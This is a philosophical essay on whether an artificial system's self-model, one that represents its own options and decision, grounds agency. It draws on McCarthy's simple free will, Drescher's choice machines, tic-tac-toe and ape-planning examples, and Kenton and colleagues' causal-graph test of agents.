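# Can a self-model that separates actions from mechanisms ground agency in artificial systems?

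## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being that can act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. This definition leaves open which systems qualify. People do if anything does, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a computer program can. One proposed answer depends on how the program represents itself.

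When a small program playing a game on a grid moves its piece left, an observer can say "the program chose to move left" or "its code returned the value 0", since the game translates a 0 into a step left and a 1 into a step right. Both reports are true and describe the same event. Philosophers of action have long worked with such double descriptions. For example, someone who flips a switch turns on the light and also, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, this is one event, intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. The two reports about the program also differ in another way, because "chose" implies that moving right was also available, while "returned 0" does not imply that there was an alternative. Given the code and the contents of memory, the program could not have returned any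 other value.

Moving left counts as an *action* when the system represents it as one of several options that its decision will settle. The *mechanism* is the process that produces the output, such as circuitry, code, the weights of a neural network or a decision rule. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does, so it covers many occasions. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on finding agents in causal diagrams, gives the example of a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If he gets grass that needs less water, he may change his watering habits in general, which is a change of policy.

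A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work and respond to what it does. A *self-model* is a system's internal representation of its own options, decision process or behaviour. Systems often have both. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, count "one's own place in it" as part of a world model, and give the example of a commuter who can walk to campus or take the bus. Walking is worth +5 if the day is dry and −5 if it rains, and the chance of rain is 0.8, so walking has an expected value of (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. If the bus has a higher expected value, the commuter should take it. The commuter's model includes the weather, the bus and the commuter's two options, but not the neurons that will determine the choice. According to *Intuitive self models 3 the homunculus*, an essay on how people picture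 their own minds, everyday thinking also leaves out the brain's machinery and attributes freely willed acts to an inner "Active Self".

A system can also have a model of the world that cannot include the system itself. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent, does well in any computable environment under certain assumptions, but it is uncomputable, so it could never be part of an environment it considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and finds the same separation of agent from environment in most leading theories of rational agency.

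### The self-model thesis

The self-model thesis holds that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Options: the system represents several actions as open to it.
- Decision: it represents its own decision as what settles among them.
- Sensitivity: that representation affects the decision, so that changing the representation, with everything else held fixed, would change what the system decides.

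*Free Agency, Personhood, and Moral Worth*, which Łukasz Stafiniak wrote with Anthropic's language model Claude, states the thesis compactly. It describes "a system whose world model contains a node representing the system's own decision", where the node also connects back to the algorithm that does the modelling. (A node is a single variable in a diagram of what depends on what.) The node corresponds to the decision condition, and the connection back corresponds to the sensitivity condition. The options condition appears only later, where the paper denies that a thermostat is "a decider among possibilities". The paper was posted on a personal site, draws on earlier work by Gary Drescher and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, and reports no experiments. It is cited here because it states the thesis clearly, not as an authority.

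A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Navigation software that offers a driver three routes represents options, but the driver chooses among them. A game program might write "two moves available, chose left" to a log file after its code has returned 0. That program represents its options and its decision, but the representation has no effect on the move. An ordinary program that scores every legal move and returns the best is a less clear case. It has a list of options, but the choosing is just the last line of code, and nothing in the program represents it. On a strict reading, the program fails the decision condition. The thesis as Stafiniak and Claude state it does not specify how explicit the representation has to be, and which systems qualify depends heavily on that.

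The self-model thesis requires less than some neighbouring accounts. According to Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, a continuing artificial self must attribute states to itself, remember its own past, hold a self-model and beliefs, and have goals and evaluations, all working together to guide behaviour. A program that forgets each move immediately after making it could still satisfy the self-model thesis. Their method still applies to the thesis, however. They treat a system's statements about itself as one source of evidence, and propose testing those statements by altering particular contents and observing how behaviour changes.

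### The thermostat

A thermostat responds to its surroundings, has two outputs and holds a room near a target temperature, yet few people would call it an agent. Adlam and colleagues, following Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, place it among "simple reflex agents". When the temperature drops below the set point, a fixed rule turns on the heat. An engineer can list the thermostat's two outputs, but the thermostat fails the options condition because, while the heat is on, nothing inside it represents the possibility of leaving it off. It also fails the decision condition because no part of it represents its own switching. It therefore has no self-model to alter, so the sensitivity condition has nothing to apply to. Turning the dial does change what the thermostat does, but the set point represents at most a temperature, not the thermostat's options.

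Adding more control machinery of the same sort would not make a thermostat an agent. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) note that modern thermostats run predictive algorithms, but still conclude that a thermostat merely reacts. They sort systems into three classes and hold that genuine agency needs the highest, in which the rule for transforming inputs itself changes with the system's past activity. Their classification of thermostats is not quite consistent, since they put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in the middle one, but neither class meets their requirement for agency. A game program with fixed code could meet all three conditions of the self-model thesis and still fail this requirement.

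Excluding the thermostat therefore does little to support the thesis, because accounts that don't require a self-model exclude it too. A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer not to draw a sharp line. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, the first of which includes representing the system's own state and available behaviours. A motion-sensitive light switch sits near the bottom. A vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room sits higher, and they see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent". On the self-model thesis, a map is not enough, because the software would also have to represent several routes as things the machine might do. A simpler design would only apply a rule for the next turn, and nobody can tell which design a vacuum cleaner uses by watching it clean.

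### Two rival definitions

Most philosophers of action start from beliefs and desires. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a being acts intentionally when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. The theory doesn't require the being to represent alternatives or the decision itself. It does require real beliefs and desires, and the dispute about AI is mostly over whether machines have any. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium held that May at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have neither, and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks many AI systems do have states that play these roles,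 and cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann that treats the matter as largely empirical. The self-model thesis also has to explain what counts as causing a movement "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The desire caused the movement, but the climber did not act. A self-model could also affect a decision in the wrong way, for example by using so much memory that the program times out and returns 0 by default. The sensitivity condition therefore also has to require that what the self-model represents makes the difference to the decision, through the comparison of options.

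The other rival definition starts from living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines an agent as a network of processes that sustain one another, and that regulates its dealings with its surroundings in a way that helps to keep the network going. Such a system draws its own boundary, is a source of activity and has a norm to meet, which is its own continuation. A bacterium swimming towards food qualifies. A Parkinson's tremor starts within the patient but doesn't count as agency, because it isn't governed by any norm of the patient's. Barandiaran and colleagues call life sufficient but not necessary for agency, and leave room for self-sustaining systems without a metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conclusion that artificial systems lack even minimal agency on this view is therefore too strong if it covers all possible machines. *Transforming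 Agency* (2024) does find that current language models fall "decisively short", and Barandiaran suggested at the symposium that contemporary AI may be intelligence without agency. This definition and the self-model thesis give opposite verdicts on simple cases. The bacterium is an agent with no evident self-model, while a game program could meet all three conditions of the self-model thesis and do nothing to keep itself running. Neither side need be wrong about any fact, because they use "agent" for different properties.

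### Determinism

The game program is deterministic, so the same code and memory contents always yield the same value. It can still have options in the sense the thesis requires, because the options condition concerns what the system represents as open. A deterministic program can represent two moves, score both and return the better one. The scoring helps determine the output, even though the output is fixed beforehand. Adlam and colleagues assume a deterministic universe to simplify their analysis of deliberation, and their account presupposes no theory of free will.

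List defends the stronger claim that the alternatives are real at the right level of description. Given a computer's exact microstate, only one next step is possible. A description in terms of beliefs, goals and options leaves out most of that detail, so several next steps may be compatible with it. In a ten-line program whose whole state is its position on the grid, the two descriptions may nearly coincide, leaving few of List's extra possibilities. The program still meets the options condition. Determinism rules out the claim that the program could have moved right given its complete physical state, but the thesis does not make that claim. Randomness would not help a system that lacked a self-model. A thermostat wired to a coin-flipping circuit really could go either way, but it would still represent nothing about itself.

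### Consciousness, free will and moral standing

The agency at issue is *functional*, meaning that it is defined by what a system's internal parts do, whether or not the system has any experience. Even in people, the feeling of acting can separate from the fact of acting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people sometimes feel they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something but feel no responsibility for the result. Stafiniak and Claude try to show this separation in nature by comparing a bee with its hive. They argue that the bee has the better claim to experience, while the hive, which weighs scouts' reports and settles on a nest site, comes closer to having the right decision architecture. The example supports their point less clearly than they suggest, because the self-relevant information they credit to the hive concerns its nectar stores, size and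 queen, and none of that information represents the hive's own decision.

Some of the literature treats free will and agency together, but they are separate matters, and the self-model thesis does not need the term "free will". Stafiniak and Claude use it for the self-modelling architecture itself. List defines it by intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over the resulting actions, without mentioning experience. Ordinary usage seems to require more. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites evidence that people ascribe free will to a robot only when they presume that it is conscious.

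Functional agency does not by itself establish moral standing, which is a claim to moral consideration for one's own sake. Kagan and colleagues want the same vocabulary used for any two systems with the same informational properties, but they add that this does not imply equal moral status. Yoshizawa and Kanai argue that a well-developed functional self makes a system a candidate for moral standing, though they grant that this step is contested and that requiring sentience, the capacity for good or bad experience, remains a serious alternative. At the symposium that Facal reports, Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency (adaptive, goal-directed behaviour) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. He tied the moral questions to the latter two. A system could satisfy the self-model thesis without ever reflecting on whether its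 goals are good.

### Three meanings of "merely descriptive"

The most common objection to the thesis is that a self-model merely describes a system and cannot make it an agent. Stafiniak and Claude themselves call free agency "a purely descriptive property", but they don't mean this as a criticism. The objection covers at least three different complaints.

One complaint is that the self-model records a decision but does not affect it. The log file is a clear example, because the piece still moves left if the file is deleted. This complaint concerns cause and effect inside a particular system, and an experimenter can in principle settle it by altering the self-model and leaving everything else unchanged. If the decision changes in the way the altered content would predict, the complaint fails for that system.

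Another worry is that the agency exists only in an observer's description. Daniel Dennett held that a system is an intentional agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, and List acknowledges that this can seem to make agency depend on the observer. List replies that a successful explanation can be evidence of a capacity without constituting it, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive. Kagan and colleagues reject observer-relative agency because it would be a property of the perspective and not of the system. Editing a self-model does not fully remove this worry, because someone still has to decide which part of the program counts as the self-model and where the system ends.

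The last complaint is that a self-model is only a description, and a description supplies neither reasons to act nor authority to decide. Suppose the game program has an accurate self-model that shapes its moves, and the model represents left and right as options and the program's decision as what settles between them. This does not show that the program has any reason to go left, or that anyone should treat the decision as the program's to make. Some philosophers raise this complaint against every causal account of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action cites Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard among those who think action has to be understood from the standpoint of whoever is deciding, which explanations from outside leave out. Experiments on the self-model cannot answer these philosophers, who could accept every result and still ask what the program ought to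 do.

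## Choosing by comparing the results of possible actions

The options condition requires a system to represent several actions as open to it. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (2005) describes roughly the minimum this could involve. He splits the process that produces an action into two parts. One part works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action with the most preferred consequences and performs it. McCarthy calls this a simple kind of free will, and says readers who object to the name may call it "imitation free will". He leaves praise and blame to a more elaborate theory.

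### How a deterministic system can have several options

McCarthy writes his theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how events lead from one situation to another. He needs four expressions:

- Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a takes place in situation s.
- Prefers(actor, s1, s2) means that the actor prefers situation s1 to situation s2.
- Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) is the action that the actor picks from a1 and a2 in situation s.
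- Occurs(e, s) means that event e really does take place in situation s.

Result leaves the future open. It gives a next situation for every action that might take place, with no indication of which one will, so a theory that contains only Result is non-deterministic. Two formulas, slightly simplified, then select a single future:

```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), otherwise a2

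Occurs(actor does Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s)
```

The formula for Choose compares the two results and returns the action that leads to the better one, or a2 if the actor has no preference. The formula with Occurs makes that action occur. Together, the formulas allow only one next situation, so the system as a whole is deterministic. It uses the non-deterministic theory internally to work out what to do.

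McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can do A1 or A2 in a starting situation S0. Result(A1, S0) is S1, in which John has $2.0 million. Result(A2, S0) is S2, in which he has $1.0 million. John always prefers the situation where he is richer, so Prefers(John, S1, S2) is true, Choose returns A1, and John does A1. If the two amounts were swapped, he would do A2 under the same formulas. John does A1 partly because he would have less money in S2, a situation that never occurs.

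In McCarthy's account, S1 and S2 are approximate situations that the agent uses to make its decision, not complete states of the world. John's situations might contain little more than a bank balance. Leaving out the rest of the world keeps both actions open, as in List's defence of alternative possibilities.

An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), defines more exactly what "can" means for one part of a deterministic system. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of signals, substituted for the part's own outputs, would bring it about. In McCarthy's example, one small machine sends a number to another, which adds it to a count that starts at 0 and never falls. The first machine's rule makes it send a 2 at the first step, so the count goes from 0 to 2 and is never 1. Sending a 1 instead would have made the count 1, so the first machine can bring the count to 1 even though it won't.

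On this definition, what a part can do depends on its position in the larger system, not on how it works inside. A thermostat can therefore leave the heat off on a cold day, since its output wire could carry the "off" signal. The options condition is stricter, because the system itself has to represent the alternatives. McCarthy thinks a program that decides by reasoning should use roughly this definition of "can" internally. While it is reasoning, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it is appropriate for it to count as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

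### Choice machines and fixed rules

The AI researcher Gary Drescher gives a similar account in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009). He imagines an agent in a virtual world, with fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. The world is a computer program, so everything in it follows from its starting conditions. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It wants the fruit and wants to avoid the fall, so it moves right. Its reasoning about what would happen if it moved left ensures that it never does.

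Drescher identifies choosing with this kind of computation. On his view, an agent really chooses even if the outcome was fixed beforehand, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was fixed beforehand. The computation is also useful, because an agent that correctly anticipates what each action would lead to will achieve its goals better than one that moves at random, or one that does nothing in particular because the future is already settled.

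The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains Drescher's contrast between two kinds of machine in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason. A *situation-action machine* follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to a person who keeps a list of such rules in a wallet and obeys them without knowing why. A *choice machine* works out the outcomes of different actions and picks an action according to how much it values those outcomes.

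A person may compare the results of possible actions on one occasion and not on another. McCarthy says that blinking to protect the eye involves no choice in his sense, but considering whether to push through bushes that might scratch the eye does. He adds that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that much training is meant to replace it with an automatic reaction. A skilled driver who brakes without considering any alternative is no worse a driver for it. The options condition therefore applies most naturally to particular decisions, and a system might meet it in one and not in the next.

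Anna Salamon, writing about how to design an artificial agent, gave a more explicit recipe for choice machines of this sort. A "could/would/should" agent has a list of actions it "could" take, estimates the payoff it "would" get from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate, which is the action it "should" take. As Salamon points out, the recipe works with any made-up list and any made-up payoffs. Suppose a programmer permanently assigns 5 to left and 3 to right in the game program from the previous section. The program compares the two numbers on every turn, but it behaves exactly as it would under the rule "always move left". It technically fits the definition, even though its payoffs have nothing to do with the board.

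Drescher's agent does better because the fruit really is on the right. A useful "would" has to depend on what the actions lead to, but neither writer claims to have a full theory of how it does. Salamon leaves open what a deterministic agent calculates when it considers an action it will not take. Drescher says that we still need a convincing theory of the "would be-if" relation, and that this matters in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the choice.

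John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes the same structure with a *type*, programmers' notation for what a function takes in and returns. If A is the set of actions and B the set of results, a model of what each action leads to has the type A → B. A chooser takes in such a model and returns an action, so its type is (A → B) → A. The notation comes from an earlier post, *(A → B) → A*, which calls it "the type of agency" and gives argmax as an example. Argmax takes a scoring function and returns the option with the highest score. Greedy John's model assigns $2.0 million to A1 and $1.0 million to A2, so argmax returns A1.

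Wentworth uses an investment to show the difference the type makes. An agent can invest any amount up to $1, and the payout depends on the amount. Suppose someone fixes the payout so that it no longer depends on the investment, and the agent's model changes accordingly. An agent that chooses by consulting the model will stop investing, since it gets the same payout for nothing. A system with a preset amount will keep investing that amount. If that amount was the best one under the old arrangement, the two behave identically until someone changes how actions lead to results.

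However, a function can have the right type without comparing results. As a commenter on *(A → B) → A* notes, it could ignore the model and always return the same action. Another comment shows that a chooser must normally give the same answer for many different models. With two moves, each leading to a win, a draw or a loss, there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible models but only two possible answers. Someone who sees only the move therefore cannot tell which model produced it, or whether the chooser used a model at all.

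### Two programs that make the same moves

In a game of tic-tac-toe with the squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, X holds squares 1 and 2, O holds 4 and 5, and it is X's turn. A search program playing X tries each of the five empty squares in its model of the game. Square 3 completes the top row and wins. Square 6 blocks O's middle row, so O cannot win on the next move. After 7, 8 or 9, O can win at once by taking 6. The program ranks these results and plays 3.

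A second program has a table that lists a move for every position. It looks up this position, finds "3" and plays 3. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or a blank, and many of them can never arise in play, so the table is small enough to store easily. If its entries match the searching program's moves, the two programs will play identically in every game.

McCarthy counts only the searching program as having simple free will, because his criterion concerns internal structure, not behaviour, and the table contains no alternatives or results to compare. He also considers a looser version of his formulas, in which the actor has preferences among actions directly. He doubts that this version is right, because he cannot see how to represent such preferences except through the situations the actions lead to. The looser version would also make the table harder to exclude,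 since an entry of "3" could be read as a preference for square 3 over the other four.

A bad move can be traced to a false prediction inside the program if the program chooses by comparing predicted results, but not if it looks its moves up in a table. In *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6*, gigasquid (2012) built a tic-tac-toe program following McCarthy's approach. It lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies, and labels the consequences with one of three "beliefs": that it will win, that its opponent will win, or that no one will. When the program once failed to block a winning move, gigasquid looked up its belief and found "No one is going to win." This false prediction caused the bad move, so correcting the prediction would correct the move.

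A behaviourist, who holds that facts about minds are facts about what a system does or would do, would reject McCarthy's verdict. No game of tic-tac-toe could distinguish the two programs, so on this view there is no reason to say that one chooses and the other does not. McCarthy could reply by supposing that three in a row now loses. A programmer could then reverse the searching program's preferences with one edit, and its moves would change in every position where that matters, but someone would have to work out the table's entries all over again. The behaviourist can answer that the edited program is a different program, so its behaviour is not evidence about the original.

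The behaviourist has a better point about where the table came from. Somebody had to fill in the entries, probably by running a search, so the comparisons took place before the game began. This is compatible with McCarthy's verdict, because the table is like a clerk who follows a manual and carries out decisions that the manual's author made. The self-model thesis concerns what a system represents when it decides, so the earlier search does not show that the table itself chooses.

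The table soon becomes impractical in larger problems. McCarthy notes that Ken Thompson built tables for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces, but that programs for the full game had to look ahead. Adlam and colleagues make the point generally. A table for their commuter would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. A system that does well across all of these has to encode facts like "rain makes walking worse", and those facts already amount to a model of what each action leads to. In an unfamiliar case, a system using a table can at best extrapolate from similar entries, which fails when features of the situation interact in unexpected ways.

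Success in many new situations is therefore good evidence that a system has a model, but McCarthy's criterion still concerns the system's structure rather than its behaviour. Adlam and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two designs is a matter of degree, because a system with a model also relies on similarities to earlier cases. A trained neural network might contain something between a table and a search, and we could not tell what it contained from its moves alone. Like McCarthy, a commenter on *Decision theory an outline of some upcoming posts*, Salamon's plan for a series on decision theory, concludes that classifying something as an agent requires looking at its internal dynamics. The commenter gives the example of a planet, which computes nothing that anyone could interpret as evaluating several choices, although some critics think a sufficiently inventive observer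 could describe even a pebble as choosing.

### The six baffles

We can't inspect an ape's reasoning the way we can read a program's source code, so McCarthy proposed an experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. With a single baffle, the ape might just learn which way to move the lever for each of the two settings. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles, which have 2⁶ = 64 combined settings. The ape would learn on 32 of them and then be tested on the other 32. If it got the prize on these without further trial and error, he thought it reasonable to conclude that it could predict the successive bounces.

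Success would rule out a memorised table, since none of the 32 test settings would have come up in training. It would also rule out luck, because an ape that guessed would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But the ape could still have used a shortcut. If each baffle either reversed the prize's direction or left it alone, the ape would only need to know whether the number of reversing baffles was odd or even, and it could learn that without imagining any bounces. To rule this out, the experimenter would need a layout where no such rule works.

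An ape that followed the bounces might still not compare two results. It could make one prediction per trial, about what happens if the lever goes left, then move the lever left if it predicts that the prize will arrive and right if it doesn't. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes a simpler process, proposed by Leahy and Carey, in which animals simulate a single version of reality and act as if it were certain. The same paper cites evidence against this proposal. Chimpanzees that had not seen which of two containers held food acted to keep access to both while they searched.

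Researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* criticises an experiment in which a falling stone might remove either of two rewards and chimpanzees seemed to be preparing for both outcomes. It argues that the chimpanzees could have behaved this way because they wanted each reward, without understanding that the stone would remove one or the other. Both experiments also concern alternative ways the world might be, which an animal could represent without representing alternative actions of its own.

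The closest real counterpart to the baffles is a vertical maze. Voelter and Call (2014) placed a reward at the top, and their subjects had to move it down through gaps on three levels, some of them blocked by traps. Younger apes and five-year-old children planned up to two steps ahead, while four-year-olds planned one. The apes were limited mainly by how well they controlled their movements, so a poor score does not show that an animal failed to foresee the consequences. *A novel test of planning ability* had apes rotate paddles to bring a reward to a goal, and concluded that they could plan step by step but not in advance of acting. These results count against McCarthy's suspicion that apes hardly ever compare consequences, but they don't show how many alternatives an ape represents at each step.

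McCarthy also described how brain activity could help show that an animal compares results. He assumed that a frog that sees two flies reacts directly, without considering what catching each would be like. He would change his mind if the part of its brain that responds to the taste of a fly became active in the same way when the frog saw each fly in turn, and the frog then chose consistently according to taste. Unlike success with the baffles, this would be evidence that the frog imagined two results and chose between them.

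### Comparing options without knowing that there are any

McCarthy notes that his formulas describe someone making a choice but leave out the person's knowledge that there are choices, and any preference for situations that offer more of them. Near the end of the same paper, he seems to contradict this when he writes that "knowledge of one's choices" is essential to any kind of free will. The two remarks are consistent only if this knowledge can be very slight, such as having a list of moves to work through.

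McCarthy's chess example from five years earlier suggests how slight the difference is. He describes an ordinary chess program as scoring the legal moves one at a time, without considering them as a set. A human player does consider them as a set, and may notice that a position is "cramped", meaning that it offers few moves that are not disastrous. McCarthy wanted robots that could also conclude that they had too few options and act to have more next time. People do this when they drive to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home if they want to. Greedy John considers only his wealth, so he cannot choose an action because it would give him more options later.

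The formulas also make it easy to overlook which parts John himself has to represent. He has to represent and rank the results of A1 and A2, but not Choose or Occurs, which belong to McCarthy's description of him. In the searching tic-tac-toe program, Choose corresponds to the last line of code, which the program runs but does not represent.

McCarthy's earlier paper takes a small step towards such a representation by formalising the thought "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy at the age of four. If a possible action leads to a situation worse than another that the agent can reach, the agent will not take that action. A program that drew this conclusion about square 7 would represent something about its own future behaviour. The options condition requires less, since the searching program meets it by ranking five squares, with no model of the process that picks one.

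## Actions and mechanisms as separate parts of a causal model

A researcher studying the searching tic-tac-toe program from outside can use one variable for the move and another for the rule that produces it, a distinction the program itself does not represent. Causal models built this way have led to a definition of agency that experimenters can test. They also clarify a long-running dispute about which part of itself an agent should imagine changing when it makes a choice.

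### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node also has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and a random term, which covers everything the graph leaves out. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates this with the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking does not cause cancer, so arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, with none between smoking and cancer.

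Suppose half of a population has the lesion, and 80% of carriers smoke but 20% of other people do. Cancer affects 30% of carriers and 5% of the rest. Of the smokers, 80% carry the lesion, so their cancer rate is (0.8 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 25%. The same calculation for non-smokers gives 10%. Someone who learns that a stranger smokes should therefore raise their estimate of the stranger's cancer risk, even though smoking doesn't cause cancer in this example. Statisticians call this *conditioning* on smoking, which means looking only at the people who in fact smoke.

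An intervention, by contrast, replaces the equation for smoking with a fixed value. Judea Pearl, who developed this approach to causation, writes do(smoking = yes) when that value is "yes". The lesion then has no influence on who smokes. Half of the people made to smoke have the lesion, as in the general population, and their cancer rate is 17.5%. The rate is also 17.5% under do(smoking = no), so smoking has no causal effect on cancer in this model.

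The do-operator separates an action from its mechanism by discarding the mechanism. For example, calculating the effect of an intervention on smoking leaves out whatever normally leads people to smoke and includes only the consequences of smoking.

### A second variable for the rule

An ordinary causal graph doesn't show the equations that relate its variables. A *mechanised* causal graph pairs each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision D, the mechanism variable D̃ represents the agent's policy. For other variables, the mechanism might be a probability or a law of nature.

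Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. Most natural mechanisms don't change in response to each other. For instance, altitude affects air temperature the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. But a firm's rule for setting prices changes when customers start reacting to prices differently.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of response, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The firm qualifies if it finds out about the change in its customers. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The definition generalises Wentworth's investment example, in which an agent that consults its model stops investing once the payout no longer depends on the investment.

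### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can move left or right, but there is ice, and sometimes the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The graph has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms:

```
Events:      Move → Position → Reward
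Mechanisms:  Move rule → Move
             Slip chance → Position
             Cheese chance → Reward
Adaptation:  Slip chance → Move rule
             Cheese chance → Move rule
```

Kenton and colleagues set the slip chance at 0.25. With a slip chance of 0.1 instead, the mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

```
Move right:  (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82
Move left:   (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18
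```

The first product in each line covers the trials when the mouse goes where it meant to go, and the second covers the slips. Moving right is better. If an experimenter changes the ice so that it reverses a move with probability 0.9, the two results swap, so moving right gets the cheese with probability 0.18 and moving left with probability 0.82. A mouse that adapts will start moving left and keep its 0.82 chance of getting the cheese, while a mouse with the fixed rule "always move right" will drop to 0.18.

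While the slip chance is 0.1, the two mice behave identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. An experimenter can find out which is which by changing the ice, because the mice would then behave differently from each other.

The experimenter also has to give the mouse a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest altering the ice on every trial and recording the mouse's behaviour once that behaviour has stopped changing. If the experimenter altered the ice on only one trial, without warning, both mice would move right and probably miss the cheese. An adaptive mouse can fail that trial and still be an agent, because it had no chance to adapt its policy.

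### How the procedure finds decisions and goals

In the mouse example, the experimenter already knows which variable is the decision and what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for discovering both, which starts by finding the arrows between variables. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. Moving the cheese mostly to the left changes the adaptive mouse's move rule, so there is an arrow from the cheese chance to that rule. Changing the ice also changes the rule, so there is another arrow to it from the slip chance.

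The mouse cares about its position only because position affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure separates *terminal* arrows, which indicate something the agent wants for its own sake, from *non-terminal* ones. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about slipping and stops adapting to the ice, so the arrow from the slip chance is non-terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph to remove, so the arrow from the cheese chance remains and is terminal.

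A terminal arrow must also disappear when the decision has no effects. If an adaptive mouse's moves didn't affect where it ended up, it would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. A steel toy mouse that turns towards a magnet hidden in the cheese also moves in a direction that depends on where the cheese is. But it would keep turning towards the magnet even if turning got it nowhere, so its movements respond to the cheese without being aimed at getting it.

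The procedure then labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something the agent is trying to increase, if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. In the mouse's graph, Move is a decision, Reward is a utility and Position is neither. For the mouse with the fixed rule, no arrows run into the move rule, so the procedure finds no decision and no agent.

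Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. For example, every agent must maximise its expected utility and be able to respond to each change the experimenter makes. They also assume that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, which is the feature the procedure uses to identify decisions. The proof is therefore good evidence that the procedure will find agents of this ideal kind, but much weaker evidence that everything it labels a decision in a messier system is one. When a person and a helpful robot share one utility, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the researcher includes.

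Allowing any goal at all creates a different difficulty. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that every mechanism behaves optimally for a system that values all outcomes equally, so even the mouse with the fixed rule would count as a rational agent with no preferences. Because this description fits any behaviour, it predicts nothing. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour also changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which again excludes the fixed mouse. They present this definition as a useful starting point for formalising agency and do not claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by the word.

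### The researcher's graph and the system's own model

The nodes for Move and Move rule belong to the researcher's graph. A system such as the mouse can pass the experimental test without having a graph of its own or representing its moves as options. The self-model thesis does require something like this, because the system's own model has to include its possible actions and represent its decision as what determines which one it takes.

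A program in the mouse's place could repeat its last move if that move led to cheese and otherwise switch, tossing a coin for its first move. When the slip chance is 0.1, a move to the right leads to cheese with probability 0.82, and the program then repeats it. A move to the left fails with probability 0.82, and the program then switches to the right. After either move, the next one is therefore to the right with probability 0.82. When the slip chance rises to 0.9, this probability falls to 0.18.

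The program's behaviour has adapted to a change in the results of its moves. When its moves have no effect, it stops adapting and is equally likely to go left or right, wherever the cheese is. The procedure would therefore label its move a decision. The program gets cheese on about 70% of trials, compared with 82% for an ideal mouse, but it still adapts in the right direction, and does so because the results of its moves have changed.

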